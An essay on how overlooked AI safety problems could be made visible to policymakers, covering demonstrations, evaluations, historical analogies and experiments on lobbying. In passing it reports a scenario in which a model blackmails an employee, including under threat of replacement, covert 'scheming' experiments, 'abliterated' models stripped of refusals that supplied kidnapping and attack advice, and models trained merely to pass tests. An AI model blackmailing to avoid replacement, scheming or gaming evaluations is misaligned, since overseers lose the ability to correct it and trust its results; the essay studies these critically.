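Policymakers may ignore a problem because it isn't important. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, one commenter proposes that researchers try to tell a clear story of how each problem could lead to catastrophe, even if the AI accepted correction and was aligned in the ordinary sense. He suggests recording how many hours people have spent trying, because the longer they fail, the more likely it is that the problem is "terminally illegible" and would never cause a catastrophe. After a quick look through Dai's list, he thought some problems were already clear and compelling, while some were esoteric and didn't need to be solved before building an aligned AI.

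The value of this test depends on how hard people have tried. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem is important. If a serious effort would produce a convincing story 60% of the time for an important problem and 10% of the time for an unimportant one, then failure lowers the chance that it is important to

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

If hardly anyone has tried to produce a clear story about a problem, the chance of having one might be only 10% if the problem is real and 2% if it isn't. Not having one then lowers the probability that the problem is real from 50% to about 48%. Dai can think of little progress on his problems outside a small group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the lack of a clear story is fairly weak evidence against most of them.

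A vague problem is harder to defend. Dai has long argued that people may need to understand metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works, before they can trust an AI's philosophy. One reply to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* calls the concept "so hopelessly broad" that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. An official couldn't make a release conditional on solving metaphilosophy, because nobody could tell when it was solved.

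Carlsmith accepts that many of these questions matter but doubts that anyone must answer them now. People often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe, and he considers such mistakes existential only if they lead humanity permanently down the wrong path. He therefore wants AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue and help civilisation handle the rest later. Manipulation is one of his exceptions, because an AI that shapes people's judgement could also stop them from noticing the mistake. His test is useful for choosing among the items on Dai's list. The strongest candidates are problems that would damage people's ability to correct other errors.

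Dai ends his list by suggesting that leaders could learn that important problems they can't see probably exist, and that it's therefore very risky to make major decisions based only on the visible ones. This would avoid having to explain every problem separately. A leader who accepted it might hold back a system even after its known faults had been fixed. But it would be hard to know when to stop waiting, since a general warning about unseen problems would always apply. The commenter who proposed the catastrophe stories thinks leaders would first need at least one example of a problem that once looked esoteric and was later given a clear and compelling story, and he had not noticed many on Dai's list.

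## Ways to make a hidden problem visible

Readers of Dai's list wanted an example of a safety problem that once seemed obscure and later became clear to people in power. The closest example among AI risks is probably the danger that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists discussed it before most officials had heard of it, and the way it reached governments shows what a more obscure problem would need to reach them too.

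### From a name to an action

Officials can do little about a problem until it has a name, a concrete example, a measurement, some agreement among credible experts, someone in government responsible for it, and an action they could take. The order can vary.

The extra help that AI gives an attacker is called "uplift". An early example came in the spring of 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to the White House. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, they held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The people in the room could see why this mattered without knowing much virology.

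In April 2025, researchers from the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and two universities found that leading models beat PhD-level virologists at advanced laboratory troubleshooting, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). The best model answered about 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for virologists in their own specialities. Experts agree less about what this result means, because a model that can advise a virologist might still be unable to guide a beginner through the work.

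CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* suggests making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, responsible for evaluating AI tools that design biological molecules. It also recommends a standard system for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Companies now compare orders with lists of known threats, but they do so inconsistently, and the lists will probably miss AI-designed agents.

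Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence described earlier, has a name and a small literature, but there is no agreed way to measure it, no one is responsible for it, and there is no obvious action to take.

Even a problem with all six may have to wait. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews research on why governments take up some problems and ignore others. Much of that research builds on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who described three "streams": recognition of a problem, development of workable solutions, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance in the short periods when all three come together. Signé also describes "problem brokers", who persuade officials that something is a public problem without promoting a particular solution, which is roughly what Dai wants researchers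 to do. Researchers in this role can influence whether officials recognize a problem, but they have little control over the politics.

A problem can take decades to become a political priority. *How integration of refugees into national health systems became a global priority* (Elnakib, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) traces a proposal to support refugees by developing the countries that host them instead of running separate relief programmes. The UN's refugee chief argued for it in 1967, but it became a global priority only in 2016, after large numbers of Syrian refugees had reached Europe. Elnakib and colleagues use a framework of 11 factors behind political priority, including credible indicators, severity, effective interventions and institutions to lead the work. They could not tell how far the new priority had changed what individual countries do.

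### Demonstrations and experiments

In April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives typed questions into "abliterated" AI models, which had been altered to remove their ability to refuse harmful requests. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and told reporters he got an answer in under three seconds, according to *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico article reprinted by the committee. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, gave the demonstration and repeated it for all of Congress on 1 September. At the second session, a staff member who had obtained a plan for a terrorist attack asked the model whether to go ahead and got the answer yes.

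A live demonstration is quick, and it is hard to dismiss as cherry-picked when officials choose the questions. Representative Don Bacon, whose district includes the centre, had not known that such models existed. Officials can also share a good demonstration with others. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, passed one from the nonprofit CivAI on to election officials in all 15 of the state's counties, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

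But a demonstration that a model will produce a plan does not show whether the plan would work or whether the user could have found it with a search engine. It also does not determine what the audience concludes. *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (Axios, 2026) reports that some committee members said the April session gave them new urgency about regulating AI. A month later, Anthropic showed a House panel how its Mythos model finds software vulnerabilities. A committee aide who watched told Government Executive (2026) that it "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models. Both reactions are reasonable, but the second favours faster deployment.

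The obvious remedy, a law requiring companies to build in refusals, may be the wrong one because it would not affect models that people have already downloaded and altered. NCITE counts more than 5,000 abliterated models, and anyone can run one on their own computer without leaving a record for the police to trace.

When a model does not display a problem on request, researchers can build a situation in which the feared behaviour might appear. In one fictional scenario from 2025, a model read an email revealing that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed him. Experiments like this made headlines and influenced the debate about AI "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share.

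Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that many of these experiments are too weak to show whether current models scheme. They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. They object to anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that attributes human motives to models. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal and added that "nothing else matters", then treated its attempts to get around its developers as a sign of scheming.

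A control condition would help to separate self-preservation from other explanations of a model's behavior. Suppose a model blackmails somebody in 40 of 100 runs after learning that the company will replace it. If it also does so in 35 of 100 runs with no threat of replacement, the threat accounts for only five percentage points, and something else in the story, perhaps its resemblance to a thriller, accounts for most of the rest.

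Summerfield and colleagues compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which her trainers took as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field. Researchers who exaggerate the results of an AI experiment risk the same reaction, which could also hurt colleagues whose work was sound.

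### Tests, scenarios and expert reports

A capability evaluation scores a model on a worrying ability, and a threshold links that score to a decision. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) discusses "if-then commitments", in which a company lists the capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it may need if a model has them. Under such a commitment, a score above an agreed level on the virology test might oblige a developer to restrict biological advice to verified scientists.

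Choosing a threshold is difficult because the danger usually comes from models that don't exist yet. To set one for weapons, a regulator would want to know which steps AI makes easier, for which attackers and by how much. Karnofsky points out that there are no incidents to study and no statistics for estimating how often they would happen. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk from a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor's core, whereas AI could affect almost anything a human mind can do. Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades to develop. He suggests that companies publish rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. A rough threshold at least gives critics something specific to correct. But companies can also weaken their commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

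Scenarios can describe dangers that are too far ahead to test. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which companies automate AI research and either lose control of their AI or narrowly keep it, depending on which of two endings the reader chooses. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* explains that the story was meant to forecast the next few years of AI progress. A story can show how one event leads to the next, which a list of risks leaves out. In a simulation exercise, officials play the president, a chief executive or the Chinese leadership. An official who has 20 minutes to decide whether to shut down a model soon notices what information is missing.

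The details that make a scenario convincing also make it less likely, because every step must happen, just as every condition for a pause must be met. Readers may still treat the scenario as a single prediction. When "AI 2027" was published, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028, but many people will judge the project by the year in its title. In simulations, the organisers decide how the AI behaves, so players who lose control of it may learn only what the organisers believe.

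An expert assessment lets officials accept that a problem is real without judging the science themselves. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can all use it. Such assessments can be slow, and two interim updates came out in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology.

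The process works badly for the problems that most interest Dai. Contributors can summarise a field only if it has published research, and they can state a firm conclusion only if most of them share it. A commonly overlooked problem will therefore get a cautious paragraph at most.

### Briefings and disclosures

In a private briefing, officials can ask basic questions without embarrassment, and companies can reveal things they would not publish. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on their advanced cyber models in April 2026. Garbarino told Axios that such meetings help Congress ask the right questions. He also spoke of protecting American AI development as China seeks an advantage.

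The typical flaw of a briefing is that the briefer chooses which problems officials hear about, and outside researchers cannot correct a briefing they did not hear. Signé cites research that describes large technology companies as powerful problem brokers, able to draw attention to some AI issues and away from others. A company has much more reason to mention a danger that its own product can fix than one that might delay the product for years.

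Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they may know about problems that their managers have hidden or failed to recognise. But they have to choose between breaking a confidentiality agreement and being too vague to help. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and published a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other connected crises. The letter attracted a lot of attention but didn't identify a specific problem that officials could investigate.

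Legal protection makes specific disclosures easier. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. But the law defines such a risk by the deaths, injuries or financial damage that a single incident could cause, so an employee worried that people were slowly losing influence to AI would have trouble showing that it applied.

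### Ozone, nuclear winter and mirror life

Scientists in other fields have also tried to warn governments about dangers that nobody could see.

| | Ozone depletion | Nuclear winter | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Laboratory chemistry, then measured losses over Antarctica | Models of smoke and climate | Inference from known biology |
| Messengers | Atmospheric chemists, later UN and US officials | Atmospheric and planetary scientists, most famously Carl Sagan | 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells |
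| First warning | 1974 | 1982 | 2010 in a magazine, 2024 in a leading journal |
| Policy response | US aerosol ban after 4 years, treaty after 13 | Missile treaty after 5 years, with doubtful connection | UNESCO committee's call for a moratorium within a year of the 2024 warning |
| Rival explanations | Cheap substitutes and industry's own interests | Soviet economic trouble and the leaders' own views | Almost nobody had to give anything up |

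In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would release their chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 on this evidence, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

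Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without waiting for proof that chlorine was causing the Antarctic hole. Researchers announced strong evidence shortly afterward. The warning about the ozone layer gave governments a reason to act, but they also had economic reasons. American companies, already subject to the spray-can ban, wanted foreign competitors to face limits too, and producers such as DuPont expected to sell substitutes. Those substitutes made the limits affordable, and US officials estimated that preventing skin cancer would be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs.

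Famous scientists publicized nuclear winter, but the evidence for it was not settled. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block sunlight over much of the northern hemisphere. The following year Carl Sagan and four colleagues estimated that land temperatures could fall far below freezing for months. Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before the scientific paper appeared. Their model had no winds or oceans, and in 1986 researchers using a more realistic model found much milder cooling. Some later climate simulations have again supported severe effects.

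Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who signed the 1987 missile treaty, later said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him. His country's economic problems, the Chernobyl accident and President Ronald Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons could also explain the treaty. Other officials understood the warning but kept their policy. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Making a danger visible to officials may therefore not lead them to hold back.

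Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to digest them, so an escape could be disastrous. *Wired* magazine described the danger in 2010, with little effect. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, supported by a technical report of about 300 pages, and asked researchers not to create such organisms. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells, and their willingness to give up that work made them more credible. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium.

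This was the fastest of the three responses and the closest to what Dai hopes for, because the scientists persuaded people without an accident or a demonstration. It was also the easiest request to grant, because the technology was probably at least ten years away and no company depended on it. Nobody knows whether the restraint would survive once a laboratory could build a mirror cell and expected to profit from it.

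For AI, the most useful difference between these cases may be what people could do about each problem. Regulators could require substitutes for CFCs, and biologists could avoid one narrow line of research. World leaders already wanted to avoid nuclear war, so nuclear winter mostly gave them another reason. An official who accepts that AI reasons badly about ethics currently has no substitute to require and no narrow activity to forbid.

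### Problems that nobody can demonstrate

Philosophical error is hard to demonstrate because an audience cannot check the answer. A model could argue so well for a false conclusion that officials would miss the error. But researchers can sometimes measure error without knowing the correct answers. Suppose they ask a model 200 moral questions, each in two wordings that should get the same answer, and its two answers contradict each other on 30 of them. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 30 of its 400 answers (7.5%) are wrong. Officials can use this figure, but it is only a minimum, because a model can also be consistently wrong.

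To make the gradual loss of human influence visible, governments could track how many loan, hiring or benefit decisions AI systems make without a person reviewing them. This number is ambiguous, because people who delegate decisions still have control if they can take them back. An agency could test whether it can do so by turning off its AI systems for a day and seeing whether staff can still do the work. If it repeated the test every year and staff got less done each time, the agency would have a measurement and a concrete example of the problem.

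Both problems also suit scenarios and expert assessments better than live demonstrations. A scenario can cover 20 years of small changes, none of them alarming on its own, and experts can explain a disagreement that no experiment will settle soon. But officials may take expert disagreement as permission to wait, particularly when a more vivid problem, such as a chatbot that plans a kidnapping, draws their attention.

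Public pressure may not help much with problems like this. In a 2024 study described by Signé, social media discussion of AI's economic effects led Congress to pay more attention to AI, but discussion of its ethics did not. An advocate could therefore present gradual disempowerment as a question about jobs and tax revenue. This might get lawmakers' attention, but a government could protect incomes and still let AI systems make most of its decisions.

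### Unseen problems and AI advisers

Dai feels somewhat hopeless about making every problem on his list clear to the relevant people. One of his fallback ideas is to teach decision makers that some important problems are invisible to both them and their advisers. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he suggests that leaders' failure to realise this may be the most important illegible problem, and that people should perhaps work on it first.

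He also offers some evidence that such blind spots are common. He says people had worried about AI catastrophe for two or three decades before anyone wrote down his fairly simple argument about legible problems. The example is weaker than he suggests, because Shlegeris gave a similar talk in 2023. Officials may be more persuaded by a record of past surprises, such as the ozone hole, which satellite software treated as a likely error.

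A review could also estimate how many problems remain unseen. Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted the method to estimate undiscovered bugs. If two independent teams look for faults in a model, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults each team finds, and m is the number both find. If one team finds 20 faults and the other 15, with 10 in common, the estimate is 30 faults in total. The teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered. If they have only three in common, the estimate rises to 100, and about 68 remain. A chief executive could understand that result without understanding any of the missing faults. But teams with similar training tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low, and neither team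 will find a problem in a shared blind spot.

Dai's other fallback, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, is to make the problems clear to future AI advisers. An adviser that had read every obscure post on metaphilosophy could explain the relevant part to a minister in plain language and answer objections for as long as the minister liked. Researchers might then only need to write a clear account of each problem and the best arguments against it. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman discusses how trustworthy superhuman advisers could transform government and might have helped people avoid COVID-19.

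But many of the problems are philosophical, so the adviser would need the competence that Dai fears AI will lack. In an interview with Forethought, he discusses whether frontier models' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, leaders might approve a dangerous system before any adviser was good enough to warn them. A reader of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* doubts that developers can improve a model's philosophical ability ahead of its other abilities, because philosophy requires precise reasoning and noticing when one is confused, and these skills would make a model more capable at almost everything.

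An official would also have to decide whether to believe the AI adviser. Its past forecasts would help the official judge its answers about pandemics, which can eventually be checked against events, but not its answers about ethics. The company that supplies the adviser may also have a conflict of interest if it is seeking approval for a new model. Consulting advisers from several companies would reduce that conflict, but models trained on much the same text could miss the same problems.

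### The costs of making a problem simpler

Officials can mistake a simple version of a problem for the whole problem. After watching a chatbot plan an attack, they may come to think AI safety means getting chatbots to refuse such requests, and may consider the subject closed once companies have made refusals more reliable. Campaigns that mention only AI takeover run the same risk, as Dai's criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests. Advocates can reduce this risk by explaining from the start what the simple version leaves out, though this makes their message less simple.

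A test can also become less reliable once developers train models to pass it. Suppose ten models have a serious fault and a test detects it in nine. The developers retrain those nine until they pass. The training removes the fault in six but only teaches the other three to pass the test. All ten models now pass, but four still have the fault, including the one the test originally missed. An official looking at the scores would be more confident than before and couldn't tell which four were faulty. Keeping some tests secret from developers makes this less likely.

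Warnings that appear to fail reduce trust in later ones. During the 1991 Gulf War, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the climate across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do this, and the damage was mostly regional. Critics used his mistake to attack the nuclear winter research.

A warning can lose credibility even when it was right. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher is reliable. The researcher puts the chance of a disaster at 30% a year, while the official believes that there is no danger if the researcher is wrong. After three quiet years, the official's confidence should fall to

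(0.5 × 0.7³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5) ≈ 26%

If the researcher had said 5% a year, it would have fallen only to 46%. Researchers who state modest probabilities can therefore keep an official's trust longer, but may have more trouble getting attention at first.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If governments had stopped all use of CFCs soon after 1974, the ozone hole over Antarctica might never have become noticeable, and sceptics could have accused Molina and Rowland of exaggerating.

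## Whether evidence and lobbying move officials

A clear report or a vivid demonstration helps only if officials respond to it. Economists and political scientists have tested whether they do by randomly choosing which officials receive a briefing, a phone call or a research result. If the chosen officials later behave differently from the rest, the message is probably the reason. Some experiments measured whether officials agreed to a meeting or changed a belief, while others measured public positions, votes or the policies governments put into practice. A message can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others.

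### Getting a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members who lived in their districts. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation told only a randomly chosen group of offices about the donations. Senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when the organisation had disclosed the donations. The donors were not rich or well known to the offices, and Kalla and Broockman expect big donors to get access even more easily.

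The experiment measured access, so it does not show that donors change anyone's mind. But access matters a great deal when a problem takes an hour to explain, because a researcher who meets only a junior aide has to rely on the aide to repeat the argument. Both AI companies and some wealthy people who worry about AI can afford to donate, so the advantage need not go to one side.

### Changing what officials believe

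*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates roughly 30% of the way towards it, so an official who expected a gain of 10 points and read about a gain of 20 would typically move to 13. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The officials were no more receptive to results that confirmed their opinions than to results that did not.

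In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people, mainly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. The policymakers were more confident than the researchers about what aid programmes achieve, although they knew less about the programmes in question. Participants also gave more weight to results that exceeded their expectations than to results that fell short. This bias was clear in some analyses but small and statistically insignificant in others, and Hjort and colleagues found no sign of it among the Brazilian officials. If the bias is real, a company's report that a safeguard worked might reassure officials more than an evaluator's report that it failed would worry them.

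Participants in the same study paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, though the evidence for this was also mixed. They did better when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval. It is therefore probably better to tell a minister that a model misbehaved in 40 of 100 runs than to give a percentage with a margin of error.

In another part of the study, 308 participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. When the evidence for cash transfers was less precise, the share participants gave to them fell by 8.4 percentage points and the share for research rose by 5.7 points. Officials who see uncertain evidence of danger from AI may likewise fund more research without limiting AI development.

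The kind of evidence that persuades officials may also be unavailable for AI. Nakajima (2021) found that American state and local education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. No country has results from a pause on frontier training that officials elsewhere could use.

All of these experiments also concerned outcomes that officials already understood, such as test scores and school attendance. An official who has never considered whether an AI reasons well about ethics has no estimate to revise. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how officials would react to a new test result for a legible problem than of how they would react to an illegible problem.

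### Changing public positions and votes

*Limits of Lobbying* provides the closest test of an expert briefing, through four experiments in two American state legislatures. Three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators expert information about bills already under consideration. This did not detectably change the legislators' positions, measured by whether they co-sponsored a bill or posted about it on social media. The same information had an effect when it came from a member of the legislature's own staff. A safety researcher who wants to explain a hidden problem may therefore do better to brief a trusted committee adviser than to approach legislators directly.

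Information about voters' opinions can also affect how legislators vote. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. They may have been unusually easy to influence, because the vote came in a special summer session and they might otherwise have known little about what voters wanted. Sending legislators survey results would also work against a pause in any district where most voters opposed one.

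Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the New Mexico data and concluded that legislators had passed the information on to colleagues, which made the total effect about twice as large as reported. A year later Coppock found an error in his code and withdrew the conclusion. The original result still stands, but there is not enough evidence that the information spread, so advocates should not assume that persuading one legislator will also persuade that legislator's colleagues.

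Constituents can also influence votes by asking for something. In an experiment that Bergan (2015) ran with Rick Cole in Michigan, legislators who received at least one phone call from a constituent about a bill were more likely to support it. The working paper's abstract, quoted by Washington Monthly, puts the increase at about 12 percentage points. The effect did not depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was. Bergan writes that in an earlier experiment, emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised New Hampshire legislators' support on critical votes by an estimated 20 points. That is encouraging for supporters of AI regulation, since businesses often oppose smoking bans, but smoking bans were already familiar to everyone, unlike overlooked AI safety problems.

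Members of Congress represent far more people than state legislators do, and *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that they get more mail, so one more message may matter less to them. Even if the Michigan effect held in the US Senate, it would help only in a close vote. Suppose 20 senators are undecided about a bill, and calls raise each one's chance of supporting it by 12 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 votes. That could rescue a bill two votes short of the 60 needed to end debate, but not one 15 short. A campaign would gain less if opponents organised calls of their own.

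### From an accepted finding to a policy

In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured whether research findings changed policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials showing that such letters work and gave attendees a short written summary. When interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the comparison group were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

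Only 38% of the invited mayors attended. The whole programme therefore led to roughly

881 × 0.38 × 0.103 ≈ 34

extra municipalities with reminders. That is a good return on a short talk, but Hjort and colleagues had chosen a policy that was cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. They also could not rule out that a simple recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked as well. And a mayor could adopt the letters alone, whereas a president who wants a coordinated pause needs at least one rival government to agree.

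Officials may ignore even evidence they helped to produce. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to letters, emails and similar messages with help from a team of behavioural scientists. Although the cities had chosen the topics and approved the designs, and the changes cost little, they adopted only 27% of the changes.

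| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New version did worse than the old one | 25% |
| New version did better, but not by a statistically significant amount | 25% |
| New version did significantly better | 30% |
| City's contact person for the trial had left | 19% |
| City's contact person still worked there | 33% |
| City had not sent such a message before the trial | 12% |
| City already sent such a message | 67% |

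The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted what a trial had tested. They were far more likely to adopt it when the trial tested a message they already sent, probably because the staff and routine for sending it were already in place. The trials were not randomly divided between old and new messages, so another difference between them could explain part of the gap, although it persisted when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. City staff remembered the result correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered it, so forgetting was not the problem. City employees said it would help most to get decision makers to make adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

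Academics and behavioural scientists who tried to predict these results expected an 11-point gap between old and new messages, but the actual gap was 55 points. AI safety researchers may be just as wrong about what stops officials from acting. If they assume the obstacle is weak evidence, they may spend a year on a more convincing experiment when they needed someone senior to put the subject on an agenda.

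For illegible problems, the city results favour adding a test to an existing review. For example, a company that already checks every model for biological risks before release could have the same staff add questions that measure whether the model contradicts itself about ethics. A pause on frontier training would need new inspectors, registers and legal powers. The comparison with the cities is limited, because a law can provide money and staff for these, which the cities' new letters usually lacked. Even so, after convincing officials, supporters of a pause would probably still have much to do before a system was working.

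### What is missing for AI

At least one large experiment has tested how legislators respond to messages about AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Stories and expert information each got more legislators to look at the material than a basic message did, and stories worked about as well as expert information. These results can help advocates write emails, but legislators who click on a link may still vote against AI bills.

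None of the studies above shows whether a briefing about AI's dangers changes a vote. The 2026 House demonstration of altered models doesn't settle it either, because attendance wasn't random and those who came may already have been worried.

One reason for the gap is that there are few legislators to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

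n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups and p is the average of their two rates of support. If a briefing raised support for a bill from 30% to 40%, d would be 0.1 and p would be 0.35. The researcher would need 364 legislators in each group, or 728 in total, which is more than the 535 voting members of Congress. Detecting an increase from 30% to 50% would take only 192 legislators in total. State legislatures are a better place to run such a trial because they have enough members for it to detect smaller effects, and they are already considering AI bills.

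Even if a briefing persuaded 10% more state legislators to support compulsory testing of frontier models, we might learn little about whether a briefing could build support for a pause. A pause would cost companies much more than testing, so they would spend more to defeat it. Most of the experiments above measured the effect of one message when nobody was working hard to counter it. During a debate over a pause, a legislator might hear from worried constituents, company lobbyists and unions at the same time.

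For hidden problems, the larger difficulty is explaining them in the time available. The Brazilian session lasted 45 minutes and conveyed one idea, that reminder letters increase tax payments. A briefing on how human morality might have come from status games would have to explain the problem, why AI makes it worse and what an official could do about it. That might well take several meetings, and the official could lose interest at any of them.

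### Problems that cause no accident

The experiments test single messages over months. Theories of agenda change try to explain why governments take up a problem at all, a process that can take much longer. The two most relevant theories here come from Kingdon, whose three streams were described earlier, and Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist.

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or show that greater harm is possible. Policymakers and the public learn of them at almost the same time, so officials cannot quietly ignore them. Earthquakes led to more discussion of how to prevent future damage than hurricanes did, partly because engineers and earth scientists were already organised and ready to press for better policy. This suggests that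 an AI accident will most help the cause of groups that have prepared for one.

His theory is discouraging for advocates working on problems that never cause an accident. A gradual loss of human influence, for example, has no date on which officials must respond. A different kind of accident could even push such problems further down the agenda. After AI agents attack a company's computers, officials will want to know how to contain agents and may have little patience for questions about moral philosophy. Advocates could still use the accident to propose a broader rule, such as requiring regulators to look for faults beyond the one that caused it.

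Such problems have a better chance of getting attention under Kingdon's model, which describes streams of problems, solutions and politics. He observed that officials notice problems through regular measurements and complaints about existing programmes, as well as through disasters. The count of unreviewed decisions suggested earlier could therefore draw attention to lost human influence without an accident. An election could make the political mood more favourable. The new Democratic majorities in Congress may create an opportunity for action in January 2027, although voters did not elect them mainly over AI.

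The need for a workable solution is harder to meet. Kingdon found that officials tend to set aside problems they can do nothing about, whereas Dai wants leaders to recognise some problems long before anyone can solve them. Dai's approach fits Kingdon's theory better if the proposed action is a delay in deployment, which officials can order without knowing the technical answer. They would still want to know what would end the delay.

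An advocate can't use either theory to estimate how likely success is. Kingdon developed his from interviews and case studies of American health and transport policy in the 1970s, and it is easier to apply after a law has passed than before. If a proposal fails, one can always say that the moment was wrong. The American ban on CFC spray cans and the restraint on mirror life at least show that people can agree to stop without an accident first, though companies building frontier AI have much more to lose by stopping than those involved in either case.

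## What AI campaigns and incidents have changed

The effects of the past four years' AI campaigns are harder to establish than those of the briefings and phone calls in the experiments, because nobody chose at random which governments would hear the campaigns. A campaigner who claims credit for a policy should be able to show that the campaign came before the decision, that it reached someone involved in the decision, and that the decision would probably have gone differently without it. Campaigners often have good evidence of the timing but little evidence that they reached someone involved or changed the outcome.

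Some arithmetic shows why the comparison with what would have happened anyway matters so much. Suppose a policy had a chance p₀ of happening without the campaign and p₁ with it, and the campaign could only have helped. If the policy then happens, the chance that it needed the campaign is

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

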